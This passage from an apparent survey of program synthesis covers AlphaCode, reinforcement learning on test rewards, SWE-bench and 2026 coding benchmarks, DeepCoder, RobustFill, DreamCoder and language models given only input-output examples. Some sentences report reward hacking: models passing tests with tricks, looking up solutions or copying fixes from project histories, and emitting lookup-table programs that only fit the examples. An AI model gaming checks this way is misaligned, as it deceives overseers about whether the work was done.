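The last step relies on correct programs giving the same outputs, while incorrect ones can fail in many different ways. Gulwani's prototype also ran the remaining programs on further inputs, but it showed the disagreements to the user. AlphaCode has no user to ask, so it chooses the largest group. For the letter-deleting task, an input such as "hellolloll" would separate the two readings. Deleting the first and last "l" gives "helollol", and deleting every "l" gives "heoo". But grouping can only choose among the programs the model has written, and on that task they were all wrong.

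AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% in simulations of ten recent contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. It solved 34.2% of a separate set of held-out problems. Li and colleagues limited contamination by training only on material published before any of the test problems appeared.

### Tests as a reward

Test results can also be used to train the model. AlphaCode's training data included both correct and incorrect submissions by human contestants, and Li and colleagues put a label in the prompt showing which was which. During contests they always set the label to "correct".

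Reinforcement learning goes further by training a model on its own attempts. The model writes several programs for a problem, a computer runs the tests, and each program that passes earns a reward. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight programs pass, so the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training compares each reward with this average. It makes the two successful programs more probable, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less probable, with a weight of 0.25 each. Repeating this over many problems changes how the model writes programs in general. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described using rewards of this kind to train R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reward then reinforces those steps as well as the code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* names reinforcement learning and pretraining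 among the lines of research behind the model it describes.

Filtering programs with tests removes candidates for one problem without changing the model. Using test results as a reward changes the model's prior, so tests from past problems affect the programs it writes for new ones, even when the new problems have no tests. In the original FlashFill, Gulwani's hand-written ranking served as the prior.

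Rewarding test results also reinforces any trick that passes the tests. The function that recognises only 383 would have earned full marks. Related cheating is now common enough that Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* publishes a "reward hacking" rate, the share of attempts that would have passed but score zero because of an integrity violation, such as looking up the solution.

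### How close this comes to synthesis from examples

Li and colleagues observe that finding any program that passes the example tests is a classic form of program synthesis and an easier version of their own task. Both traditions then need something besides the examples to choose among the programs that pass. Gulwani uses a ranking, and AlphaCode uses the size of its groups of programs.

However, the information about the wanted program comes from different sources. AlphaCode's vocabulary has 8,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁹⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The example tests keep roughly one sample in a hundred, which gives less information than seven yes-or-no answers. The trained model does almost all of the remaining narrowing, working mainly from the description.

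The Woodall task shows how much a description can contribute. A Woodall number has the form n × 2ⁿ − 1, and 383 is the one for n = 6. Given only the three tests, a synthesizer could reasonably return a program that checks whether the input equals 383, rather than one that uses this formula. The word "Woodall" rules that program out, provided the model learned the term in training. In this tradition, the description specifies what the program should do, and the tests mostly check whether it does so.

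FlashFill also uses its examples earlier. It builds its graph from the output text, so it never constructs a program that fails the first example. AlphaCode samples each program independently, so a failed program does not affect the next. Reinforcement learning lets test results shape later attempts, but mostly on later problems. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, run their code and revise it after an error, so the results shape later attempts at the same problem. This too could come from ordinary programming practice.

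Language models given examples and no description are a harder test of how far the two traditions overlap.

### The benchmarks of late 2026

The results from 2021 and 2022 are out of date. Short, self-contained tasks no longer separate the leading models. By late October 2026, 31 models had a perfect pass@1 score on SvelteBench, a small benchmark for code in the web framework Svelte. Developers now test models on tasks set in large existing codebases.

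The best-known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 and takes its problems from issues that developers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests check that the model's fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI helped produce a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that a model had often failed, 59.4% of which had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. The auditors also found contamination, since every model they probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

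Programming by example depends on requirements that appear only in the examples. The SWE-bench auditors counted requirements that appear only in the tests as defects, partly because the model never sees the tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description did not mention.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In the paper that introduced it, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 led with 23.3%. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly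 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Scores also depend on the software around the model. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 nano solved 37.4% of tasks with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis built its index of coding agents from three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks that agents carry out at a command line, SWE-Atlas-QnA has 124 technical questions, and a version of FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, created *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to test whether the maintainers of a real project could accept a model's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive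 a weighted score.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports scores for the newest models as of 9 November and results on another benchmark, FrontierSWE v2. The table combines them with Cognition's figures.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
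| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | – |

The comparison is imperfect, because on FrontierCode Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one.

Cognition argues that models have become very good at following complete specifications. It cites a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster replacement for part of a graph library. The program must match the results of a named version and run at least 5,000 times faster. FrontierCode's requests, by contrast, are deliberately informal. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model has to find and fix both. It must also infer unstated conventions from the existing code, much as FlashFill infers an unstated rule from finished rows.

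## DeepCoder and DreamCoder: neural networks that guide search

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers in programming by example trained neural networks without written descriptions, mostly to speed up the kind of search synthesizers already used. DeepCoder's network makes one prediction before the search begins, RobustFill's network writes the whole program, and in later systems the network guides each step of the search.

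### DeepCoder: predicting the ingredients

Balog and colleagues designed a small language for lists of whole numbers. A program is a short sequence of steps, and each step applies a function to an input or to an earlier result. Ten functions, such as SORT and SUM, work alone. Five others, such as MAP and FILTER, need a small operation to apply, and the language offers 19 of these, including "multiply by 4" and "less than 0". That makes 34 ingredients in all. One four-step program reads:

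```
b = FILTER (<0) a
c = MAP (*4) b
d = SORT c
e = REVERSE d
```

The program turns [3, −5, 8, −2] into [−8, −20]. A person who saw only the two lists could guess some of its operations, because the output numbers are all negative, multiples of 4, and in descending order. Balog and colleagues trained a network to make such guesses.

DeepCoder generated its training data automatically. It enumerated programs in its language and discarded those with a redundant step or a shorter equivalent. It worked backwards from a limit on the size of the numbers to find inputs that each program could handle, then ran the program to get the outputs. The code of each program shows which functions it contains, so the data needed no manual labelling. The network reads five input-output examples and estimates the probability that the program contains each of 34 functions, but it does not predict their order.

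The search procedure that used these probabilities best, "sort and add", begins with the most probable ingredients and tries every program it can build from them. If none fits the examples, it adds the next most probable ingredient and repeats the search.

Suppose, as Balog and colleagues do in their analysis, that the cost of searching for programs of T steps with C ingredients grows as Cᵀ. For four steps and all 34 ingredients, that is 34⁴ = 1,336,336 programs. The program above needs six ingredients. If the network ranks those six at the top and the search adds one at a time, it tries 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + 6⁴ = 2,275 programs. The saving depends on the worst-ranked ingredient that the program needs:

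| Rank of that ingredient | Programs tried | Compared with 1,336,336 |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 2,275 | 587 times fewer |
| 10th | 25,333 | 53 times fewer |
| 20th | 722,666 | 1.8 times fewer |
| 34th | 9,768,353 | 7.3 times more |

One badly ranked ingredient can cancel the whole gain, because the search repeats old work each time it restarts. The search still finds the program eventually, but it takes longer. Good predictions save more work on longer programs. With five steps and the same six ingredients, the saving grows from 587-fold to about 3,700-fold.

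Balog and colleagues tested each search method on 500 three-step programs, none of which behaved the same way as a training program. They measured how long each search took to solve a given share of the tasks, with and without the network. Without the network, the search ranked program components by how often they occurred in the training programs, so the network's speedup comes from its use of the input-output examples.

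| Search procedure | Speed-up at 20% solved | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 15.2× | 3.9× | 2.9× |
| Sort and add | 62.2× | 54.6× | 31.5× |
| λ², an existing synthesizer, with sort and add | 80.4× | 94.6× | 6.2× |

With sort and add, solving 60% of the tasks took 27 milliseconds instead of 861. The researchers then tested a network trained only on shorter programs on five-step programs, of which there are about 10¹⁰. They report speed-ups of one to three orders of magnitude over a wide range of search methods.

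These tests used five examples per program, with numbers as large as 256, which probably reveal more about the program than the examples a user would type. The language has no explicit loops and could express only the simplest programming-contest problems.

### RobustFill: writing the program directly

Balog and colleagues also tried a network that wrote the whole program piece by piece. It needed 292 seconds to solve 20% of the three-step tasks, while sort-and-add search solved the same share in 1.3 milliseconds. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) made this approach work on FlashFill's problem of editing text in spreadsheets.

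Their network reads the examples character by character and writes a program in a language similar to FlashFill's, with additions such as changing the case of letters. A mechanism called attention, which lets the network give more weight to particular characters at each step, raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points. For training, the researchers sampled 256 million random programs, generated random strings that each program could process, and ran the programs to get the outputs. Training took about a day on two graphics processors.

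The test set was 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. The network received four examples for each task, and its program had to be right on all six held-out rows to count as a solution. The best version solved 92% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the best earlier neural system. Devlin and colleagues say random training data worked because the network learns what the functions do, not which programs are common.

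RobustFill still relied on search. The network's single most probable program reproduced the four examples only about half the time, so the researchers kept up to 1,000 of the most probable programs, ran each on the examples, and returned the highest-ranked one that reproduced them all. They also ran unfinished programs. Programs in this language mostly join pieces from left to right, so the search could drop any unfinished program whose output did not match the beginning of the wanted text. This added about five percentage points.

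When the examples contained typing errors, RobustFill solved about 80% of the tasks and FlashFill in Excel 2016 solved 6%. With clean examples, both solved 92%, although FlashFill's developers had worked on exactly these tasks. Devlin and colleagues had put random errors into RobustFill's training examples, and they chose the program whose outputs came closest to the given ones. FlashFill's algorithm depends on matching text exactly, so a mistyped letter can remove the right program from its graph.

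The same team trained a network to write the missing outputs directly, without a program, much as Microsoft's =COPILOT function later did. It got all six held-out rows right on 53% of the tasks, against 81% for a comparable network that wrote programs. On a third of the tasks it got some but not all rows right, which happened less often with the network that wrote programs. A program tends to be right on every row or on none, which suits a user filling a whole column.

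### DreamCoder: a language that grows

People designed the languages of DeepCoder and RobustFill, and neither system could add to its own. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that extends its language as it solves problems. It starts with some basic functions and typically 100 to 200 tasks, then repeats three phases:

1. **Solving.** For each task, the system lists programs in order of their probability according to a neural network, and keeps up to five that solve the task.
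2. **Compressing.** It looks for fragments that the solutions have in common and adds a fragment to its library as a new function if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network on tasks it has solved and, in equal measure, on imagined tasks. To imagine a task, it samples a random program from the library and runs it on inputs from the real tasks.

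DreamCoder's compression rule measures length in bits, but counting symbols illustrates the same principle. Suppose two solutions have 12 symbols each and share a fragment of nine. If the library stores the fragment once, each solution shrinks to its three other symbols plus the new function's name, and the total falls from 24 to 9 + 4 + 4 = 17. If only one solution contained the fragment, storing it would raise that solution's total from 12 to 9 + 4 = 13, so the system would leave it out.

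Shared fragments are often hard to see in the code as written. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number both go through the list one element at a time, but their code may differ. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms. For one such pair of programs, it stored about 10¹⁴ rewritings in a graph with about a million nodes, using the version-space idea behind SMARTedit and FlashFill. By comparing the rewritings, DreamCoder found the function `map`, which applies any operation to every element of a list.

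Ellis and colleagues use a rule of thumb to explain how the library and the neural network each reduce the search. The difficulty of a search is roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each choice. Suppose a program has 12 function calls in a language of ten functions, which gives 10¹² possibilities. Adding five library functions might shorten the program to five calls but would raise the breadth to 15, leaving 15⁵ = 759,375 possibilities. If the network then narrows each choice to four plausible functions, 4⁵ = 1,024 remain.

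DreamCoder's learned library shortened its program for sorting a list from 32 function calls to five. The search found the short version in less than ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than 10⁷² years to find the long one.

They applied DreamCoder to eight domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218 | About 20 new functions, including `filter` |
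| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | 3.7% solved before learning, 79.6% after |
| Drawing with a simulated pen | 160 images | Nearly all test images |
| Block towers | 107 | Nearly all test towers |
| Text patterns | 256 columns of web data | Patterns for phone numbers, dates and prices |
| Curves | Polynomials and ratios of polynomials | Formulas without unnecessary parameters |
| Physics | 60 laws and identities | 93% after eight cycles |
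| Basic programming | 20 | All 20, starting from part of the 1959 Lisp language |

DreamCoder's text-editing test tasks came from a 2017 contest, where the best entrant, CVC4, solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same time and number of processors. The contest supplied a hand-picked set of operations for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

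For physics, DreamCoder first built functions for working with vectors, then a general inverse-square formula, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Its data came from the equations themselves, so they contained no measurement errors.

Ellis and colleagues also ran versions without the network and versions that could not add to the library. The full system always solved the most test tasks, and on the drawings and towers no alternative solved more than 60%. DreamCoder is therefore a real hybrid, since the network and the growing library both improved its results. It needed a lot of computation, though. A domain typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, and the 20 basic programming tasks used about a year of processor time.

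### Steering every step

DeepCoder's network makes its prediction before the search starts, so the prediction cannot take into account what the search finds. *CrossBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses a network throughout the search. It searches from the bottom up, starting with the inputs and a few constants, applying functions to them, and storing every new value for later use. Plain enumeration would try every combination of stored values, but CrossBeam's network selects which ones to combine next, based on the stored values and the desired output.

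CrossBeam was compared with BUSTLE, an earlier system whose network scores each stored value while the search still works through all combinations. With a limit of 50,000 candidate programs, CrossBeam solved 62% more text-editing tasks than BUSTLE. It did not beat BUSTLE in elapsed time, because running a network at every step is slow. The researchers attribute part of this to comparing their Python code with BUSTLE's optimised Java. Unlike BUSTLE, CrossBeam is not guaranteed to eventually reach every program in the language.

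DeepCoder's 19 small operations were fixed in advance. *LambdaBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2023) lets the search build its own, such as "add 1, then square". This search is harder to guide, because such an operation has no value until it receives an input. LambdaBeam therefore runs each operation on 16 fixed sets of inputs and gives the network a summary of the results.

On 100 handwritten list tasks, LambdaBeam solved an average of 67.2 within ten minutes each, 24% more than λ², the next best method. It also beat a language model with 62 billion parameters that had extra training on Python and received only the examples. LambdaBeam had about 13 million parameters and ran on one graphics processor, while the language model used 16 accelerators. On a second set of 100 randomly generated tasks, many of the language model's wrong programs were chains of conditions that listed the examples,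 which LambdaBeam's smaller programming language did not allow. A year later, the language model that Li and Ellis fine-tuned overtook the best neural search from this study.

### What the guided searches shared with Codex

RobustFill and Codex both use a network to write many programs and keep those that pass, but they differ in what the networks learned from. The two traditions also share some researchers, such as Charles Sutton, who worked on both CrossBeam and Google's MBPP benchmark.

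| | DeepCoder, RobustFill, DreamCoder | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Small and specialised | Python |
| Training programs | Generated by the computer | Written by people |
| Specification | Examples or other data | Mostly a description in words |

The older networks did not use the meanings of function names, so renaming SORT to F17 throughout DeepCoder would not have changed its training. Codex, by contrast, depends on names and comments. Random programs are also a weak guide to what people want. They worked as training data for RobustFill because nearly every program in its language does some kind of text editing, whereas a random Python program would rarely do anything useful. DreamCoder is closer to a language model in this respect because it samples its imagined tasks from a library built from real solutions, but it learns each domain separately and from very few tasks.

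Balog and colleagues hoped to improve DeepCoder by generating training programs with models of real source code and by adding natural-language descriptions. Progress on both came from models trained on code and text. Li and Ellis later used a language model to write training programs. They described one of their methods as a wake-sleep algorithm, the term also used for DreamCoder's cycle.

### What remains in use

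Researchers still use the small languages to test methods. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) evaluates a method on the DeepCoder, LambdaBeam and RobustFill domains. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses the DeepCoder domain to test a network that invents its own language.

*VeriBase* (2026) traces two later library-learning systems back to DreamCoder. LILO combines a language model with a faster compression algorithm, and DreamProver applies the wake-sleep cycle to mathematical proofs, collecting reusable lemmas. *Program-Synthesis-Driven Autodesign of Universal Unitary Operators* (2026) extends DreamCoder itself to break matrices down into simpler ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people form reusable concepts. Psychologists had already applied DreamCoder-style compression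 to that question.

Guided search now often relies on a general language model instead of a network trained for the purpose. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) prompts a language model for a handful of programs in a given small language. Many of these break the grammar or fail the examples. Narcissus repairs those it can, adds recurring fragments to the language as shortcuts, much as DreamCoder adds to its library, and then searches without calling the model again. At each step, it favours the choices that the model's programs made in the same position. For instance, if they all end by adding a full stop, that operation scores high at the end of a program and low elsewhere.

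Every choice also keeps a minimum score, so the search can recover when the model's programs are wrong. This helped on 587 tasks that manipulate strings of bits, where the model's own programs solved only about 1%. Narcissus solved 350 of these tasks, and unguided enumeration solved 302. A search guided only by how often the model's programs used each rule solved at most 102, because it almost never tried rules missing from those programs. On DeepCoder's list tasks, Narcissus solved about three times as many as unguided enumeration, and it also did well on the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark.

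On 70 text-editing tasks, the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 20% on its own and GPT-4o solved 31%. Narcissus solved 47% using DeepSeek-V4-Flash's programs. None of the models tested was among the strongest available in August 2026, so the results show how much search helps a weaker model working in an unfamiliar language. A leading model might benefit less from search.

Naik, Mathur and colleagues (*ReaComp*, 2026) went further and had language models write the search program itself. They gave coding agents about 100 records of another model's attempts at programming-by-example tasks, and the agents wrote synthesizers that run without a language model. The hard test had 1,216 tasks, each requiring up to 20 text replacements in the right order.

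| System | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 32 attempts per task | 68.4% | $57.83 |
| One synthesizer written by Claude Code | 69.7% | $2.00 |
| Seven synthesizers together | 84.7% | $7.11 |
| Seven synthesizers, then gpt-oss-120b on the rest | 85.8% | $19.89 |

On an easier set with at most five replacements, the language model scored 93.8% and the seven synthesizers scored 91.3%. Search therefore did better on the longer programs, where there are the most possible sequences. Naik and colleagues used an open-weight model for this comparison and did not run the strongest commercial models on the hard set.

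## Language models given only examples: string and list tasks

Codex and its successors write code mostly from descriptions, so the most direct comparison with the older tradition is to give a model only input-output examples. In *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 172 programming tasks and found that scores fell by more than 60% when examples replaced the usual descriptions. The best of the six, GPT-4o-mini, solved about three tasks in ten, with ten attempts at each.

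Fu and colleagues give the example of a function that takes three whole numbers and returns true for (1, 2, 3) and false for (10, 5, 2) and (5, 2, 3). The intended rule is that the first two numbers add up to the third, but "the numbers increase" and "the first number is 1" fit just as well. When a model's program fitted the examples but was wrong, they gave the model new examples on which the program failed, such as (2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 5), both false. This rarely helped. For some models, over 95% of eventual successes came in the first round. Some programs were just a list of "if" statements, one for each example.

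### Training on invented examples

Li and Ellis also found that ready-made models were poor at programming by example, and they tried to fix this with further training, or fine-tuning. The obstacle was data. The web holds vast amounts of code, but very little of it comes with representative inputs and outputs. Li and Ellis therefore made their own data:

1. They collected a small set of seed problems with solutions, such as 50 problems about lists.
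2. They showed some of these to a language model and had it write new programs and inputs of the same kind.
3. They ran each program on its inputs to get the outputs, so the outputs were always right for the program.
4. They fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open model already trained on source code, to produce the program when given only the inputs and outputs.

RobustFill's training data came from the same procedure, but with random programs. Programs that a language model writes in Python are closer to what people write. Li and Ellis trained models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, and the larger was only slightly better. For each test problem, the model wrote many programs, and the system discarded those that failed an example and returned one of the rest at random.

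The tests covered list, text-editing and drawing tasks. The list tasks were like DeepCoder's but included harder procedures. The text-editing tasks came from SyGuS and from a harder collection published by Microsoft's PROSE team. In the drawing tasks, the program had to move a simulated pen to reproduce a picture. The model received the picture as a grid of digits, each giving the brightness of one area.

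On lists, the fine-tuned model beat the best symbolic search and GPT-4. On drawings, it solved 90% of the test problems, more than DreamCoder and more than two later systems that also received a description of the picture. The results on the harder text-editing tasks were:

| System | Returned program right on every held-out input | Found a right program at all |
|---|---|---|
| FlashFill, in Excel for Mac | 33% | – |
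| FlashFill++ | – | about 100% |
| Fine-tuned 33B model | 82% | 88% |

The gap between 82% and 88% comes from cases where the model wrote a correct program but the random choice fell on a wrong one that also fitted the examples. Gulwani and colleagues reported only the second measure for FlashFill++, their 2023 successor to FlashFill. The language model beat the synthesizer in Excel by a wide margin but scored below FlashFill++, the best synthesizer, on that measure. The measure does not show how often FlashFill++ would have picked the correct program.

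Writing Python also let the model solve more kinds of tasks. Given "NY" → "New York" and "CA" → "California", it wrote a program containing a table of American states. A search in FlashFill's language could not produce that table, because the names are not in the cells.

The model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of samples per problem, which is usually far fewer programs than an enumerative search tries. Sampling took a few minutes on one graphics processor, whereas Gulwani's prototype had answered in a tenth of a second. Li and Ellis considered a model of this size impractical for someone doing a small task on a laptop.

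Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, found a similar pattern in tasks that involve rearranging a whole table. GPT-4o scored 0.797 with one attempt, compared with 0.571 for the synthesizer Foofah and 0.473 for Microsoft's PROSE. Each synthesizer did better on its own developers' tasks than on those from the other's developers. The score gives partial credit for each correct cell, and the model's prompt included the test input, so the comparison favours the model somewhat. Running a synthesizer first and calling the model only when the synthesizer failed scored higher than using either one alone.

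### What makes a problem hard for the model

Enumeration finds short programs first, so its difficulty depends on the length of the program wanted. Li and Ellis tested whether the same was true of their model. They compared the computation each problem needed with three quantities:

- the size of the program;
- its improbability under the prior, meaning the distribution of invented training programs, before seeing any examples;
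- its improbability under the fine-tuned model after reading the examples.

They measured a program's improbability as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, as in information theory. A program with probability 1/256 therefore has a length of 8 bits, and a system that samples at random needs 256 attempts on average to draw it.

The third quantity predicted difficulty best, and the first two predicted it poorly. The model was therefore using the examples to decide what to write. If it had ignored them and written plausible programs for the filter to sort out, the second quantity would have predicted difficulty well. Some of the third quantity's success follows from arithmetic, since a sampler needs more attempts to draw a less probable program. As Li and Ellis acknowledge, the result does not explain why the model gives some correct programs a high probability and others a low one.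 The corresponding question for FlashFill has a clear answer, because its language either contains the program or does not.

The fine-tuned model also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The 7B model solved 76% of the harder text-editing tasks when its training data came from similar seeds, but 59% when the seeds came from the easier collection. To reduce this loss, Li and Ellis gave the model new problems without solutions, added each program that worked to the seeds, generated fresh training data and repeated the process. The model then solved about 16% more of the unfamiliar text and list problems, and a model trained on short drawing programs found nearly three times as many long ones. The models still could not solve problems very different from any they had already solved. A purely symbolic search does not have this weakness because it does not rely on statistical assumptions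 about which problems it will be given.

### CodeARC: querying a hidden function

Li and Ellis gave their model a fixed set of examples. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lets the model collect more. A hidden Python function takes the place of the user. The model starts with ten examples and can query the function on inputs of its choice, up to 30 examples in total. It can also submit a program to a checker up to twice. The checker searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ, and if it finds one, the model receives it as a counterexample. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always agree, so a program that passes may still differ from the hidden function.

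The benchmark has two versions. One shows the function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`, and the other calls every function `solution`. Wei and colleagues tested 18 models, including these:

| Model | Solved with real names | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.3% | 13.7% |

Wei and colleagues also measured how often programs in a general-purpose language fit ten examples but are still wrong. Across both versions, o3-mini's first program reproduced the ten examples on 67.6% of the problems but passed the checker on only 38.9%, so more than four in ten of the programs that fit the examples were wrong. With extra queries and a second submission, it solved 56.1%.

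In one case the hidden function checked whether all the elements of a list were different. The model's first program compared them in pairs. The checker found a list whose elements Python cannot store in a set. The hidden function, which used a set, stopped with an error on this list, but the model's program returned an answer. The model then switched to a set and passed. By this standard, a correct program must also reproduce errors that a user might not want.

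Fine-tuning helped much less here than in the narrower domains Li and Ellis studied. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on records of a stronger model that could see each hidden function while working. Llama's score rose from 13.7% to 15.0% without names, and from 19.3% to 25.3% with them.

Researchers have extended the idea from functions to larger systems. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a coding agent must rebuild a whole program by observing the finished version's behaviour, and any code that behaves the same way is acceptable. *ChiProgramBench* (November 2026) does the same for hardware. The agent sends signals to the pins of a hidden circuit and must design a circuit that responds identically. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 trials, GPT-6 Astra in 20, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in seven. A typical trial by GPT-6 Astra took more than five hours and about 400 tool calls. GPT-6 Astra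 succeeded in 25 trials when it was given guidance on the circuit's function. Current frontier models thus still fail most of the time when they must work out a complex specification from behaviour alone.

### Choosing the next question

A CodeARC agent relies on the language model to decide which inputs to ask about. Chan and Cotterell calculate the choice instead, using the language model as the prior over programs. Their algorithm runs as follows:

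1. It draws a fixed set of test inputs. Programs that give the same output on all of them count as one group.
2. It samples programs from the language model and estimates the probability of each group from the programs that fit the examples so far.
3. For each test input, it calculates how much information the answer would provide, and asks about the input with the highest value.
4. It discards the programs that the answer contradicts and rescales the rest. If too few useful programs remain, it samples new ones.
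5. It stops when one group holds more than half of the probability, and returns a program from that group.

The programs from the opening section show how step 3 works. After the example 2 → 4, x + 2 had a probability of 0.5, 2x had 0.375 and x² had 0.125. The expected information from an input, in bits, is

information = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the total probability of the programs that would output y.

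| Input | Outputs of x + 2, 2x and x² | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 bits |
| 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 5, 6, 9 | 1.41 bits |

The algorithm would therefore ask about 3, and any of the three answers would settle the matter.

Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the right group starts with probability p, which is at most one half, and every answer carries at least γ bits. This means that the algorithm never gave any possible answer a probability above 2^−γ. By Bayes' rule, each answer divides the right group's probability by the probability of that answer, so it multiplies it by at least 2^γ. The search ends once some group passes one half, which gives

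number of questions ≤ ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 1/64 and every answer carries at least one bit, the limit is six questions. If the answers carry only half a bit, it is 11. The limit depends on how plausible the right program was at the start, and the number of competing programs does not enter into it.

The bound guarantees that the search stops, but the search can return a wrong program if a wrong group with a larger prior fits every answer. In the example above, x + 2 had exactly half of the probability, and with slightly more, the algorithm would have returned it without asking a question. The language models' overconfident priors make this kind of error common.

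On the version of CodeARC without names, and with ten starting examples, the results were:

| Model | Model chooses its own queries | Chan and Cotterell's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |

The algorithm achieved this without the two calls to the checker that the agent had. Other ways of choosing inputs within the same algorithm were about as accurate but took more rounds, so the information rule mainly reduces the number of questions. Returning a program from the largest group at the start, without asking any questions, was significantly worse.

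This is a hybrid system as defined in the opening section, but all six models are small. The highest score on CodeARC without names is still o3-mini's 52.7%, from March 2025. Neither study included a leading 2026 model, which would probably do much better.

### Simple programs first

*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of programs that merely list the examples. It illustrates this with a function that returns [2, 2] for 4, [2, 2, 2] for 8 and [2, 3, 5] for 30. Many people would recognise these as prime factors, but a language model can satisfy the examples with a table of stored answers, which fails on 9 or 100.

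DIO-Agent starts from a simple program and has a language model edit it repeatedly. It runs each version and returns the errors to the model. The examples arrive in order, from short and simple to long. The prompt tells the model to try the simplest kind of change first: a constant, then a variable, then a condition, then a loop. For example, when the task is to list a number's prime factors, returning an empty list works only for 1, and returning the input in a list works for 2 and 3. Adding a condition that divides by 2 a single time handles 4 but not 8. Handling 8 requires a loop, which then works for every number. The system also scores programs lower if they are long or if their code overlaps with the examples.

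Gulwani's hand-written ranking for FlashFill also favoured simplicity, but Dong and colleagues took their order of changes from test-driven development, a practice in which programmers write the tests before the code. They tested the system on their own benchmark, IO2CodeBench, which has four categories of task. With the model DeepSeek V3.2, the average scores in May 2026 were:

| Method | Solved |
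|---|---|
| Classical programming by example | 14.6% |
| Language model, prompted directly | 32.2% |
| Best competing system that evolves programs | 49.6% |
| DIO-Agent | 58.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger model, scored 44.4% when prompted directly and 57.3% with DIO-Agent. The procedure therefore mattered much more than the choice of model.

### PBEBench: chains of rewrites

Most CodeARC functions are ordinary Python. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks built from a single operation, which replaces every occurrence of one short string with another. The hard part is combining several of these replacements in the right order. Naik and colleagues took the idea from historical linguistics, where researchers explain how words changed over centuries through an ordered series of sound changes.

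Suppose the first rule turns "c" into "wa" and the second turns "aa" into "i". Applied in that order, they turn "cab" into "waab" and then "wib". In the opposite order, the second rule has no effect because "cab" contains no "aa", and the result is "waab". Linguists say the first rule feeds the second. A rule can also remove text that another rule needs, which is called bleeding.

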